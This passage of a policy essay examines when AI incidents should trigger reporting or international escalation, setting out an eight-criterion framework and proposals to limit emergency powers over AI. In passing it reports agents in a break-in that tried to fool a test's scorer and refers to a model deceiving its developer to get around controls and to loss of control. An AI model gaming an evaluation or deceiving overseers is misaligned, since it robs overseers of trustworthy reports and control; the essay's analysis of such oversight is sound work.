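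These deadlines are fixed dates, so they do not depend on anyone proving that a model is dangerous. Fixed dates are appropriate for hiring auditors, which costs little and should produce evidence. But the auditors must be hired a month before the standards are due, and the deadlines do not specify what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem. An audit would become part of a trigger point only if a bad finding led to a stated action.

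### Incidents that should raise the alarm before anyone is hurt

Most legal duties to report an AI incident begin only after harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds this pattern in both the EU's AI Act and SB 53. Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident until it leads to harm, such as an injury. The developer may never learn of that harm, because it happens on someone else's computers. The one clear exception in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It is doubtful that the Hugging Face break-in falls under that exception, since most of the agents were trying to fool the scorer of a test.

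Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Whoever assesses the incident works through them in order.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
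| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

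The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert or discards it. The third criterion serves as the early warning because any of its three events leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. It is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues think such a trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as a loss of control, so it would have been escalated even though nobody was injured.

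*Acting on Early Warnings Before the Science Is Settled* applies the framework to ten cases to establish whether each would have triggered escalation, at which step and on what evidence. It then varies the facts to show when the result changes. Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. A Chinese-linked group's use of Claude for espionage triggered escalation at once. Grok's production of up to 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour triggered it only because the images were assessed together.

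The test was useful but small, and the people who designed the framework also applied it. The results depended heavily on judgement. The fake images counted as severe harm overall, although they did not reach the "severe" level in any single category. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no response because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That may have been right, since the accused already knew some toxicology, but requiring too much certainty about AI's role at the first step could bring back the delay that the third criterion is meant to prevent. The work also reflects the rules as of April 2026, before the summer's break-ins.

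Some harms have no single event that could serve as a trigger. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so a trigger based on the existence of such users would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which set a tolerated level of fraud and respond when losses rise above it. A regulator might, for example, require an investigation if the share of users at risk rose to 0.1%, though companies would first have to agree on how to count these users.

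Even with better definitions, a trigger would still depend on who sees the evidence. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that some patterns show up only when several developers share data, and that journalists and intelligence agencies found some influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems. Developers are the first to see most early signs of other dangers, but they have the least reason to report them. A trigger meant to take effect before harm occurs therefore needs a law requiring developers to report these signs.

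### Emergency powers with an expiry date

An alarm can also give officials too much power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but that these laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. A frightened governor could use these powers against AI. In a poll the institute cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity.

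The Cato Institute wants legislatures to limit governors' emergency powers over AI before an emergency occurs. To declare one, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would still expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states set such limits only after governors had used their powers. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

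The demand for objective findings is the hardest to reconcile with early warning. The institute's example of a suitable trigger is an AI attack that has already disrupted the power grid. It also says that a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, yet the company may be the only one that can see the danger coming. Evaluators who already work inside the company could check such a warning within hours. A legislature could also let an unconfirmed warning justify a brief hold on one model and require an independent finding for anything broader or longer.

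Expiry dates don't have this drawback, because they leave a governor free to act in the first hours. The proposals concern state governors, but a similar 14-day limit on the Commerce Department's order of June 12 would have ended it on June 26 unless Congress approved an extension. On June 26 the department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations. Under such a limit, it would also have had to explain publicly why everyone else should keep waiting.
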